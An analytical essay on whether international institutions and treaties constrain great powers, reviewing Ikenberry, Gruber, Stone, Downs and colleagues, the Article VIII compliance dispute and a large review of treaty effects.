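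Keohane and Martin cite some evidence that rules have effects of their own. Ronald Mitchell studied three issues involving oil pollution at sea and found that compliance depended on the type of rule. New rules on the kinds of tanks ships could use sharply affected how much oil crews deliberately discharged. The balance of power does not easily explain why compliance would differ between rules on the same subject, though tanker design is far from a vital interest. John Duffield studied NATO, where the stakes were higher, and found that the alliance's norms and rules kept members' conventional forces at stable levels, which theories based on the structure of power could not explain. Martin found that states cooperated much more closely on economic sanctions when international organisations were involved. Governments may turn to organisations when they already agree, so she did not treat this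 correlation as proof and added case studies.

### Could an institution change what a state wants?

In the repeated game, institutions change what states expect and what they stand to lose, but not what they want. Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape politics, think this misses how states' past treatment of each other shapes what they want and whom they fear. Wendt (1995), in *Constructing International Politics*, accepts all five of Mearsheimer's assumptions, including anarchy and uncertainty about intentions, but denies that they make states rivals. He points out that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because Americans regard the British as friends. Wendt doesn't predict peace, since states that arm against each other can come to see each other as enemies.

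Wendt also objects to the usual test of institutions, which looks for the effect that remains after controlling for power and interests. If institutions helped form those interests, the test leaves out part of their effect. Any definition of constraint that holds interests fixed has the same problem. To include this effect, a researcher would have to measure constraint against the aims a state had before it joined the institution, or would have had if it had never joined.

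Ruggie (1995) notes in *The False Premise of Realism* that when the United States helped to found NATO, President Truman chose a single guarantee covering every member equally. The diplomat George Kennan, a leading realist, preferred specific commitments limited in duration and scope. Successive American governments also encouraged European unification, although realists would warn against building up a possible rival. Ruggie cites Steve Weber, who tried to predict NATO's form from what policymakers knew in 1949 and found it difficult, if not impossible, to derive the equal guarantee from either realist theory or a theory of rational self-interest.

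This fits neither theory well, but it does not show that an institution changed American aims. The ideas Ruggie describes came before NATO and helped shape it. He also attributes them to geography. The United States lay far from most possible enemies, so narrow calculations of interest tended to keep it out of distant crises until it was too late to avoid the worst.

Two of Keohane's examples suggest how to separate the constructivist account from the rationalist one. One prisoner, a Mafia member, keeps silent because he fears punishment. Another would feel so guilty about betraying her partner that she would rather serve the longer sentence. If the Mafia disappeared, only the first would confess. Researchers could look for cases in which monitoring lapsed or a state's alternatives to cooperating improved. If the state soon broke the rule, the rule had probably not changed what it wanted.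 If the state kept the rule to its own disadvantage, and private records showed that its leaders never seriously considered breaking it, that would favor the constructivist account.

Even this evidence can mislead. In the exchange with Nau and Schweller, Jervis notes that NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status, which helps to explain why Germany has no nuclear weapons. A state in that position may keep to a rule because it can't break it quickly, even if it wants the same things as before. Jervis also quotes Mikhail Suslov, the Soviet Communist Party's chief ideologist, who argued in 1981 against sending troops into Poland on the grounds that the Soviet Union had done so much for peace that it could no longer change its position. Jervis treats this as a sign that the Soviets' earlier stances had influenced them. But Suslov also dwelt on the good effect of Leonid Brezhnev's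 visit to West Germany, which sounds at least as much like concern for reputation.

Martin and Simmons describe surveys from the late 1950s to the early 1980s that tested whether officials and legislators who took part in international organisations came to view them more favourably. Their findings conflicted, and none connected attitudes to policy. People who already favoured the organisations were also more likely to work with them, so their favourable views may not have resulted from taking part. A stronger study would record officials' views before they took up their posts, compare them with similar colleagues who stayed at home, and check whether any change in views affected a policy decision.

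Jervis accepts that an institution will not stop a major power from breaking the rules once its leaders decide their interests call for it. He thinks institutions matter earlier, by shaping what those leaders want and which options they have. But he admits this influence is hard to trace and easy to confuse with the influence of history in general. He also thinks it has been stronger among Europeans than in the United States, whose power and insularity let it resist much of the pressure to change.

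## Why would the strongest state accept limits, and how much does it give up?

Keohane asked whether rules could outlast the dominance of the state that sponsored them. In *After Victory*, the American political scientist Ikenberry (2000) asks why a state would accept rules for itself at the height of its dominance. He looks at the ends of great wars, when the old order has collapsed and the winner suddenly has far more power than anyone else. He thinks the winner has three choices. It can dominate, using its strength to win each dispute. It can abandon the others and go home. Or it can try to build a lasting order that weaker states accept.

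Weaker states fear that the victor will dominate or abandon them, and they have little reason to trust a mere promise that it won't. In Ikenberry's account, the victor reassures them by joining institutions that limit how it can use its power, and in return they commit to rules that favour it. This exchange is called self-binding.

The victor gains by accepting limits because its lead will shrink. In the letters by Jervis and colleagues, Nau quotes Ikenberry's remark that the leading state is "sitting on a declining power base". In an invented example, a victor that dominates gains 10 in the first decade after the war, 6 in the second and 2 in the third, as other states recover. If it builds an order instead, it gains 7 in each decade. It gives up 3 in the first decade but gains 1 more in the second and 5 more in the third, for a total of 21 instead of 18. A short-sighted government would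 still dominate, because the order is worth more only if the government values gains in each decade at least about 68 per cent as much as the same gains in the decade before. That is an annual discount factor, *δ*, of roughly 0.96.

The example also assumes that the others still follow the rules in the third decade, even though they could by then limit the former leader to 2. Ikenberry's argument therefore depends on institutions being hard to leave. He calls Keohane's kind of theory "unsticky" because it treats institutions as contracts that solve particular problems.

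### Returns to power

Ikenberry's central idea is that institutions can limit the "returns to power", meaning what a state can gain from being stronger for a while. In a constitutional democracy, the party that wins an election governs, but it cannot jail its opponents or cancel the next vote. The losers can accept defeat because they know their losses are limited and temporary. Ikenberry thinks some international orders have come to work a little like this. Orders that rest only on a balance of power or on coercion do not, because nothing in them stops a state from pressing its advantage as far as it can.

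He expects the bargain to be most attractive when inequality is greatest. A victor with a huge lead can more easily give up gains now for gains later, and weaker states are most eager to bind a state that could crush or abandon them. This seems to conflict with the repeated game, in which a state with better outside options is harder to hold to a rule. Both could be true, because if weaker states badly want an agreement, the victor can get one while conceding little. Great inequality may therefore make institutions more likely but loosen the limits they place on the strongest member.

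Ikenberry also thinks democracies are better at making such bargains. They debate policy in the open, so foreign governments get fewer surprises. Foreigners can also lobby officials and legislators, which gives them what Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, calls "voice opportunities". But voters can replace a government that made a promise with one that rejects it.

Ikenberry's evidence comes mainly from three peace settlements. In 1815 Britain led, but most of the powers were not democracies, and a proposal for a general security guarantee failed because they could not make binding commitments. He singles out the Russian tsar's eccentric and highly personal foreign policy. In 1945 the United States had a bigger lead than Britain had in 1815, and its main Western partners were democracies. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the founding of the UN, the IMF, the World Bank, NATO and several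 alliances in Asia.

The settlement of 1919 fits the theory less well. The United States was strong and its Western partners were democracies, yet the bargain failed. Ikenberry largely blames President Wilson's stubbornness, clumsy use of American power and missed opportunities. He may be right, but a theory has not passed a hard test if it explains two cases out of three and the third has to be attributed to bad statesmanship. Another problem is that fear of the Soviet Union could explain much of the cooperation after 1945. Ikenberry accepts this, so he relies heavily on the survival of the Western institutions after the Soviet collapse.

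### What the United States kept

Ikenberry himself writes that the United States tried to lock other states into the post-war institutions while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that institutions effectively limit a dominant state. He pointed to American presidents who overrode or ignored their allies. Eisenhower refused to back Britain and France when they attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, Kennedy changed NATO's nuclear strategy against allied opposition, and Nixon opened relations with China without consulting Japan.

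Schweller had a different explanation for why America's allies did not band together against it after the Cold War. He thought they trusted its intentions, because it had little history of conquest and shared their goals. Nau objected that this is hardly a realist explanation, since realists expect great powers to expand when they can. Schweller replied in the same letters that the United States had expanded, by rushing to enlarge NATO and sending troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans. He did not think this was the record of "a bound hegemon".

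These examples show that the United States kept a good deal of freedom, but mostly to act without its allies or against other countries. Ikenberry's bargain is supposed to protect the allies themselves. Charles Glaser, another American political scientist, noticed this gap in 2019 and made a more general objection. He argued that a strong state that breaks an agreement gets the benefits now and loses some reputation and future cooperation later. When the stakes are high enough, the benefits outweigh the losses. Those are the cases in which weak states most need protection, because their protector might attack them or desert them in a war.

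Glaser thinks weaker states join anyway because an alliance with some risk is better than facing an enemy alone, especially if the strong partner seems to have little interest in exploiting them. After the Second World War, he argues, Britain and France did not trust a purely European institution to restrain Germany, so they wanted American power on the continent. He also rejects the concept of a "liberal international order" as an explanation of American security. The concept covers relations among members, so it explains little about the Soviet Union then or China now, and he thinks older theories of alliances and bargaining explain the rest.

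Trachtenberg (2025), in *The Rules-Based International Order*, checks Ikenberry's account of NATO against the diplomatic record. He accepts that the alliance made it harder for the United States to leave Europe. A unilateral promise to defend West Germany, even with American troops there, would have carried less weight than a formal alliance that included Luxembourg and Iceland. But he finds that NATO did little to limit American actions while the United States stayed. During the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962, American officials planned with Britain and France for a blockade of the city, but they were prepared to act alone if the other two refused. The United States had set up its own military command in Europe partly so that it could act alone.

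The allies defeated some American plans. In 1950 they resisted pressure to rearm West Germany quickly, even though the United States threatened not to send combat troops. In 1954 France refused to ratify a treaty for a European army that the Eisenhower administration badly wanted. Trachtenberg credits the allies' political weight more than NATO's rules, because the United States needed the allies to build an effective counterweight to Soviet power. That need gave them leverage, the ability to withhold something the stronger party needs or to harm it in a way that matters to it.

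Trachtenberg also doubts that there was ever a bargain. In his view, the Europeans deferred to the United States when they feared what it might do otherwise. His main example is West Germany's acceptance in 1963 that it would have no nuclear weapons, which Jervis had credited partly to NATO's success in meeting German needs. If Trachtenberg is right, the United States mainly gave up the option of leaving easily. That is still a limit, and it relates to the fear of abandonment, one of the two fears in Ikenberry's theory. There is much less evidence that institutions limited the other, domination.

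Ikenberry describes American relations with Europe as multilateral, while those with East Asia rest on separate alliances with each country and looser economic arrangements. Japan and South Korea got fewer rules binding the United States, yet they stayed in their alliances too. This suggests that protection and access to American markets, which Ikenberry calls the "realist" half of the bargain, may have been enough to win consent. The comparison with Europe is far from exact, because the two countries had fewer neighbours they could turn to instead.

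### Privileges in the rules

The Security Council was openly unequal from the start. According to Trachtenberg, President Roosevelt told Stalin in 1943 that four powers should act as policemen. They would send an ultimatum to any state that threatened the peace, and if it refused, they would bombard and possibly invade it. The UN Charter replaced the four policemen with five permanent members and gave each a veto.

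The Shapley-Shubik index estimates how much power the veto gives. It assumes that the fifteen Security Council members declare their support for a resolution one at a time, in random order. The member whose support completes a winning coalition is pivotal, and a member's power is the share of orders in which it is pivotal. A resolution needs nine votes, with no permanent member opposed. A temporary member is therefore pivotal only if it comes ninth, after all five permanent members and three of the other temporary ones, which happens in about 0.19 per cent of orders. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006), citing earlier work by Barry O'Neill, reports that the ten temporary members together have less than 2 per cent of the power, while each permanent member has 19.6 per cent. The index ignores politics, since it treats every order as equally likely,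 but it shows how unequal the voting rules are before anyone applies pressure.

The American veto in the IMF is a similar privilege. Trade law looks more equal. GATT's escape clause let any government suspend a concession if a surge of imports seriously harmed a domestic industry. The United States had already put a similar clause in its 1942 trade agreement with Mexico. A small country can also use such a clause, but it has more to fear if a large trading partner objects.

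These privileges mean that a powerful state gives up little by joining, but they also make it hard to say what it does give up. The veto lets a permanent member block the Council's orders, but it does not let that member pass resolutions alone. To get sanctions or an authorisation of force, even the United States needs eight other votes and no veto from the other four permanent members.

### Joining because the alternative is worse

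In Ikenberry's account, a strong state has to accept limits in return for weaker states' consent. Lloyd Gruber, an American political scientist, thinks it often doesn't have to. If strong states can go ahead without the others, they can remove the status quo as an option, so a weak state has to choose between joining and being left out. In *Ruling the World*, Gruber calls this "go-it-alone power". The following invented payoffs show how it works.

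| | No agreement | Strong states agree without the weak one | The weak state joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak state's payoff | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Strong states' payoff | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The weak state would like everyone to stay at 5, but the strong states prefer to go ahead with the agreement. The weak state then joins because it gets 3 by joining and only 2 by staying out. It joins voluntarily and under no threat, yet it is worse off than before the agreement. It has a little leverage because its membership is worth 1 to the strong states, so they would give up at most 1 to get it.

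In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber (1999) argues that the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) worked this way, with Mexico and Canada strongly disliking the agreement but joining so as not to be left behind. A government can ask to join something it wishes had never started, so the Mexican president's request for talks in 1990 does not rule this out. In *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, Gruber (2009) applies the same reasoning to European monetary cooperation. He accepts the liberal institutionalist view that some institutions matter, but expects them to give most weight to the states that can do without them or can take away the option of keeping things as they were. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Rosecrance credits Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions but disputes his explanation for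 their growth.

World trade talks are an even clearer example. GATT and the WTO normally decide by consensus, so any member can in principle block a deal. Richard Steinberg, an American legal scholar, found that governments tended to open rounds of talks through procedures that treated them as equals, but that the United States and the European Community used the size of their markets to close them.

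At the end of the Uruguay Round in 1994, the United States and the European Community joined the new WTO and withdrew from the old GATT agreement. Other countries had to accept the WTO's rules as a package, including rules on patents that many developing countries had resisted. A country could still refuse, but it would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets in the world. Steinberg thought consensus still had some value because it helped the powerful find out what others would tolerate and made the result look more legitimate than an order from the two would have.

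The fact that weaker states joined an institution freely does not show that the strongest state gave up anything to win their consent, which weakens one common argument for self-binding. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to ask what the strongest state could have done if the weaker states had stayed out.

### What does a vote cost?

Even a permanent member of the Security Council has to win votes from states with almost no formal power. Kuziemko and Werker used data on American economic and military aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001 to test whether the United States pays for those votes. They compared each country with itself over time, because larger regional powers serve on the Council more often and may get more aid anyway, which would distort a comparison between members and other countries. They also adjusted for worldwide changes in aid from year to year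 and for regional trends.

American aid rose by an estimated 59 per cent when a country joined the Council. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, since the estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. The variation between years is more convincing. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Members got essentially no extra aid in the years with the fewest articles, but their aid rose by nearly 170 per cent in the years with the most. That increase fell to about 110 per cent when they also adjusted for income, political conditions and war.

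Countries campaign for seats years ahead, so they could hardly have planned to serve during a crisis. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election, rose in the year it was elected, peaked in its second year on the Council and fell back soon after it left. If aid had risen because the country had become more important or its needs better known, the increase should not have disappeared so quickly.

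Aid from UN agencies rose by only 8 per cent on average, which could easily be chance, but by 53 per cent in the most newsworthy years. Most of the effect came from UNICEF, the children's agency, where the United States has long had great influence. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, a later working paper with voting data from 1960 to 2015, examines the choice between American aid and IMF loans. It argues that governments reward friendly countries openly and use international organisations to pay countries that voters at home distrust.

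Besides paying for support, the United States cut aid to Yemen after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq in the Gulf War. But aid that follows Council membership does not prove that any particular vote changed, because some governments may have taken the money and voted as they had always intended.

Both sides of the debate can use this research. Realists can say that a rich state used its wealth to buy votes for a modest sum. The average country in the sample received about $26 million a year in American aid, in 1996 dollars, so an extra 59 per cent would be about $15 million. But Kuziemko and Werker point out that if the Council had no independent effect, as strict realists hold, there would be no reason to pay its temporary members. The extra payments suggest that the United States wanted something only the Council could give, and that *p* in the earlier arithmetic was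 small but above zero.

### Rules with an override

Much of strong states' power in institutions lies outside the written rules. Randall Stone, an American political scientist, explains this with a theory he calls informal governance. In his theory, weak states accept an institution because its formal rules give them a say in ordinary times. The strongest state accepts those rules because everyone understands that it can override them when its vital interests are at stake. Without that understanding, the strongest state might not join, and the institution would be much less valuable to the others. Stone's main example is the IMF, where the United States usually leaves lending to the staff but steps in for borrowers it cares about. He found that the IMF tended to be more lenient with countries that mattered to the United States.

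Stone's theory implies that the strong state cannot use its override too often. Suppose a weak state gains 3 in an ordinary year under the rules and loses 8 in a year when the strong state overrides them. If overrides happen in a share *q* of years, membership is worth an average of 3(1 − *q*) − 8*q* a year, or 3 − 11*q*. If the weak state would get 0 outside, it stays as long as *q* is below about 27 per cent. If Gruber is right and staying out would leave it with a loss of 2 a year, it stays as long as *q* is below about 45 per cent. A strong state that wants to keep its partners should therefore save its overrides for the cases where they are worth most and follow the rules otherwise.

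Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, gave a similar account from the weaker side. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) told the World Economic Forum that countries like his had always known "that the strongest would exempt themselves when convenient" and that trade rules were enforced unevenly. They went along because the "fiction was useful". American dominance helped provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system and ways of settling disputes. He said this bargain no longer worked, because great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains to coerce their partners.

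Carney was trying to rally other middle-sized powers, so he had reason to make the break sound sharp. His speech is still good evidence that at least one close American ally knew about the override and accepted it. It also suggests that allies look for other partners when the strong state overrides the rules more than they will accept. Carney said that allies would diversify, and that Canada had signed twelve trade and security deals on four continents in six months, besides new partnerships with China and Qatar. Each deal gives Canada better alternatives to the United States and makes American pressure a little less effective.

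But the consequences of overrides may be slow to arrive. Carney conceded that great powers can act alone for now because of their markets and military strength. He complained that when middle powers negotiate separately with a dominant state, they compete to be the most accommodating. If the strong state mistreats them one at a time, each may choose to protect its own access and let others protest. The limit on overrides is then much higher than the calculation for a single country suggests.

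### Does such a rule still constrain?

A rule with a known override can constrain a powerful state only when too little is at stake to justify using the override, so it constrains the state on ordinary matters but not on vital ones. Weak states may still benefit a lot from such a rule, since most of their dealings with a great power are over ordinary matters. But it gives them little safety in a crisis, and it would be a mistake for a state to plan its defence around it.

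It matters whether a state loses anything by using its override. A permanent member that vetoes a Security Council resolution against itself may be embarrassed but keeps all its privileges. A state that overrides the rules informally uses up some of the other members' willingness to cooperate. An unwritten privilege may therefore restrain a strong state more than a written one, as long as the other members can respond.

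The same weaker states can also affect how much of the strong state's behaviour the rule governs. If they have few alternatives, the strong state loses less by overriding the rule and can treat more matters as exceptions, until the rule prohibits only things the strong state never much wanted to do. It then complies almost all the time without being constrained. If the weaker states had better alternatives, or agreed to respond together, the strong state would lose more by overriding the rule, and the rule would govern more of its behaviour.

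In the letters, Schweller suggests a test of whether institutions have a lasting influence on states. If habit and learning matter as much as Jervis thinks, states should deviate from the rules less over time, even while the dominant power declines. If they deviate more, the rules probably depended on its strength. This is a reasonable test of whether an order can outlast its sponsor, but it doesn't isolate the limits on the sponsor itself. To do that, researchers would need to list occasions when the United States could have gained something modest by overriding a rule, based on what officials wanted beforehand, and count how often it held back. Stone's theory predicts that it would hold back often when the gain was small and rarely when it was large. If it overrode the rules about as readily for small gains as for large ones, the allowance would not be real either.

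## Does widespread compliance show that treaties bind?

The American legal scholar Louis Henkin remarked that almost all nations observe almost all of international law almost all of the time. In the early 1990s the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes built a theory on this record. They thought governments seldom break treaties on purpose, and more often fail to comply because the treaty is vague, the state lacks the money or officials to carry it out, or economic and social conditions change in ways it can't control. Punishment does little about these causes, they argued, so states need clearer ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what everyone is doing. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom called scholars who hold this view the managerial school.

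The managerial school also had practical objections to punishment. Retaliation harms the state that retaliates and can set off a long series of reprisals. Chayes and Chayes added that only major powers can impose sanctions alone, and that sanctions work best against weak states. If they are right, hardly any state can punish a powerful one, so a good compliance record among powerful states would be strong evidence that rules can work without an enforcer.

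### Easy pieces

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good, but argue that this may mean little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that has cut none. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But her own orchestra may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. States similarly choose what their treaties require, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

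To judge compliance, one therefore has to know how much the treaty required states to change their behaviour, which Downs and colleagues call its depth. A treaty that caps a tariff at 10 per cent has no depth for a government that wanted 8 per cent anyway. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating what states would have done without the treaty from the situation when it was signed, or from the trend before that, though they admit that both estimates are crude.

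Some useful treaties need no enforcement. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives as examples the rules for bank transfers between countries and for emergencies at sea. Governments may disagree about which procedure to adopt, but once they have one, none gains by using another. Much of the law that Henkin had in mind may be of this kind, and we cannot infer from near-perfect compliance with it how states behave when they would gain by breaking a rule.

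### How deep can a treaty go?

Downs and colleagues made the argument precise with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty. The treaty cuts both tariffs by the same amount. If one country cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a set number of periods, a milder threat than the permanent breakdown in the repeated game described earlier. With a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, and even endless punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than 37.19 per cent.

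The limit exists because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In the quadratic version of their model, the extra gain from cheating rises with the square of the cut. The following payoffs are invented, but they have the same form and reproduce both results. If both countries cut their tariffs by *x* per cent, each gains *x* − 0.01*x*² a year. A country that cheats gains a further 0.321*x*² that year, then nothing while the punishment lasts. A punishment of *N* years deters it if

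0.321*x*² ≤ (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᴺ)(*x* − 0.01*x*²)

When *δ* is 0.95, the sum in the first bracket approaches 19 as the punishment gets longer. Replacing the sum with 19 and solving for *x* gives a maximum cut of about 37.2 per cent.

| Cut in both tariffs | Yearly gain from the treaty | Extra gain from cheating once | Years of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 8.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 32.1 | 5 |
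| 20% | 16 | 128.4 | 11 |
| 30% | 21 | 288.9 | 26 |
| 40% | 24 | 513.6 | No length is enough |

Two governments that doubt they could sustain a long punishment would sign the 5 per cent treaty. Both would comply fully with hardly any enforcement, but tariffs would still be 95 per cent.

The countries in this model are equals. If one of them had other markets and lost only half as much in each year of punishment, the deepest cut it would keep to would fall from about 37 to about 23 per cent. A strong state's record of compliance may therefore be less informative than a weak state's, because a treaty with equal terms must be shallower for a strong state to comply with it.

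None of this shows how many real treaties resemble the model. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument fails if most treaties solve coordination problems, as the managerial school tends to assume. Downs later compared a set of environmental agreements and found a correlation of 0.74 between their depth and the strength of their enforcement. The argument predicts such a correlation, but it might also arise because governments that care a great deal about a problem want both demanding rules and strong enforcement.

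Keohane and Martin used oil pollution at sea to show that the type of rule matters, and the case also gives some idea of how enforcement works. Until 1978, ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. Then new rules required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school credits transparency, since an inspector can see a tank more easily than a discharge. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

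### The dispute over Article VIII

In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) looked for selection effects in an actual treaty. IMF members that accept Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports. A government running out of foreign currency may badly want to break that promise. It cannot formally withdraw its acceptance, but the IMF does not directly punish members that never accept.

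In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons analysed data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 per cent of their observations, and the others did so in 76 per cent. After adjusting for economic conditions such as growth, reserves and the balance of payments, she estimated that acceptance made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. She thought governments kept their promise not to restrict payments because breaking it would damage their reputation with investors.

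Von Stein noticed that countries changed their behaviour before they signed. Starting about four years before signing, the share that restricted payments fell from 70 to 31 per cent, and in those years countries already behaved much like those that had signed. This is partly because the IMF usually urged members to sign only after they had removed most or all of their restrictions.

Adjusting for economic conditions does not solve the problem, because some reasons for signing, such as a government's new belief in open markets, do not appear in the data. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together, predicting whether a country signed, whether signatories restricted payments, and whether non-signatories did. If hidden factors make a country both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments, the errors in the signing equation will be negatively correlated with those in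 the payment equations. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, which is strong evidence of selection if the model is right. Among non-signatories it was weaker and could have been due to chance.

With this correction, the treaty reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them. In the second year the effect was almost zero, compared with 23 points under the standard method. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen. Becoming a signatory takes enough effort to deter governments that don't intend to comply, so investors can treat a signature as evidence of a government's intentions even though signing doesn't change what it does.

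Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied in the same journal issue that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may be sincere when it signs and still be tempted to break its commitment in a later crisis. They also argued that if governments lifted restrictions early because they planned to sign, that change should count as an effect of the treaty too. Von Stein had considered this explanation and doubted it, partly because countries were more likely to restrict payments in later years than in the year they signed. A government worried about its reputation would be unlikely to comply until it signed and then stop.

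Their statistical objections were more damaging. Von Stein's equation for signing included a variable that marked every year after a country had signed. Because that variable perfectly predicts that the country is a signatory, the method has no valid solution. Simmons and Hopkins also ran her model without its correction for hidden selection. Among countries that had last restricted payments a year earlier, the estimated effect was 16.4 points without the correction and 12.9 with it. Most of the drop from Simmons's original figure came from other choices, above all how to allow for the time since a country's last restriction. The effect nearly vanished a year later with or without the correction, so the correction did not cause that decline.

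Simmons and Hopkins then tried matching, which compares each signatory with a similar country that did not sign. They took 66 six-year periods in which a country signed in the fifth year and looked for counterparts among 1,634 periods without a signature. They found good matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. The matched countries had similar records of restrictions, and were also similar in openness to foreign capital and GATT membership, which Simmons and Hopkins used as signs of political will. Signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signature and 24.2 points in the next. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second estimate runs from 3.9 to 43.1, and the interval for the first just includes zero.

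Matching can adjust only for measured factors, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge, so it does not resolve von Stein's worry about hidden motives. Her method addresses that worry but relies on untestable assumptions about the hidden factors. Still, the two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both find that the raw gap of 50 points greatly exaggerates the treaty's effect, and both find some effect at first. It is harder to say whether that effect lasts, because the matched comparison ends one year after signing.

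The dispute provides very little evidence about powerful states. The United States accepted Article VIII in 1946, and Britain, France and West Germany did so in 1961, before the data begin. Most of the signings that Simmons and Hopkins compared were by smaller or poorer countries, which had more reason to worry about investors' trust. A country whose currency other countries hold as a reserve seldom needs to ration foreign exchange.

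### What 224 studies found

Steven Hoffman, a Canadian international lawyer, and his colleagues tried to collect all the quantitative research on whether treaties work. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, as he describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Their 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* reported the results and statistically synthesized the 82 better studies. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects.

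According to the blunt title of their article, treaties had "mostly failed". Poirier and Hoffman are more careful in one passage of *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, where they write that many treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied". These are very different verdicts, because a treaty that nobody has studied well may be working.

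Pooling studies does not remove selection effects that are present in the individual studies. The bias can run in either direction. Countries that already want to trade with each other sign trade agreements, which makes the agreements look effective. Repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, which makes those treaties look harmful. The review linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, and Poirier and Hoffman themselves suggest that such governments could be the reason. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* describes two studies of the UN Convention against Torture with opposite results. In one, signatories were less likely to torture a year after signing, while in the other, the treaty made torture more likely.

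Another difficulty is that the reviewers combined results by converting each one into a Z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error. A tiny effect in a huge dataset can therefore score higher than a large effect in a small one. Trade statistics are unusually plentiful, so part of the advantage of trade treaties might come from having more data.

The reviewers also concluded that enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to improve treaties outside trade and finance. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This supports Downs and colleagues against the managerial school, but the evidence is thin because it depends on two treaties. According to Down To Earth, only two of the five environmental treaties in the review had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime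 issues and security did.

Effects were also largest when researchers measured them from the date of signature, much smaller after ratification, and absent after the treaty entered into force. Hoffman thinks this shows that treaties work by socialising governments during negotiations. But von Stein explains a similar pattern in the Article VIII data by the kind of country that signs. A government that changed course shortly before signing would produce the same result even if the negotiations had no influence on it.

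Like most research of this kind, the review reports averages across states. Its protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, planned separate comparisons by subject, enforcement, type of outcome, number of member countries and study design, but none between strong and weak states. Studies that count each country once a year give the United States the same weight as Luxembourg. The average effect therefore doesn't show whether a treaty constrains great powers, since they could ignore a treaty with a large average effect or be constrained by one whose average effect is zero.

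### What great powers sign, and what they break

The best evidence about great powers in this debate comes from Downs and colleagues, who examined the arms control agreements the United States had made since 1945. They found that most were shallow, so keeping them took little restraint. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at about the level both sides had already planned, and it let both expand their submarine forces. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed each side's nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

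The treaties at the end of the Cold War went much deeper. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and START cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, although neither treaty provided for punishment. Downs and colleagues discount them because the Soviet political system then disappeared, so its earlier plans may be a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. This is less convincing for the INF Treaty, which the Soviet Union signed in 1987, four years before it dissolved. But either side could have answered cheating by building missiles again, so cheating carried a risk even without a formal penalty.

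The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was deeper still, and states broke it more often. It limited the warships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan in particular violated it systematically and often in secret. Its cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20 per cent heavier than announced. Ambiguity in the treaty explains some of the disputes, such as the one over what counted as a fortification on Japan's Pacific islands, but it does not explain the *Atago*'s misreported weight. Downs and colleagues also cite the battleship *Yamato*, which was nearly twice its announced weight, but Japan began building it only in 1937, after the treaty had lapsed.

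Yet the United States, Britain and Japan scrapped or cancelled dozens of large warships under this treaty. All three wanted to save money, so the treaty was not the only reason for the cuts. It still probably changed great powers' behavior more than the 1972 agreement did, even though the 1972 agreement has the better compliance record.

Lack of capacity is an even weaker excuse for rich states. Downs and colleagues list American sugar quotas, European payments to oilseed producers and Japanese limits on beef and citrus imports among the violations of GATT. These governments understood the rules and had the officials to apply them, but they were protecting politically important industries. Developed countries were also often the main violators of the old fisheries agreements, even though they could have afforded to monitor their fleets.

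The United States also did much of the enforcing. Between 1974 and 1994 it imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it took to GATT. When members agreed to deeper trade rules in 1994, they made it almost automatic for the WTO to authorise retaliation. Downs and colleagues saw this as proof that states want stronger enforcement when they take on harder commitments. But this system depended on a working appeal court, which the United States has since disabled.

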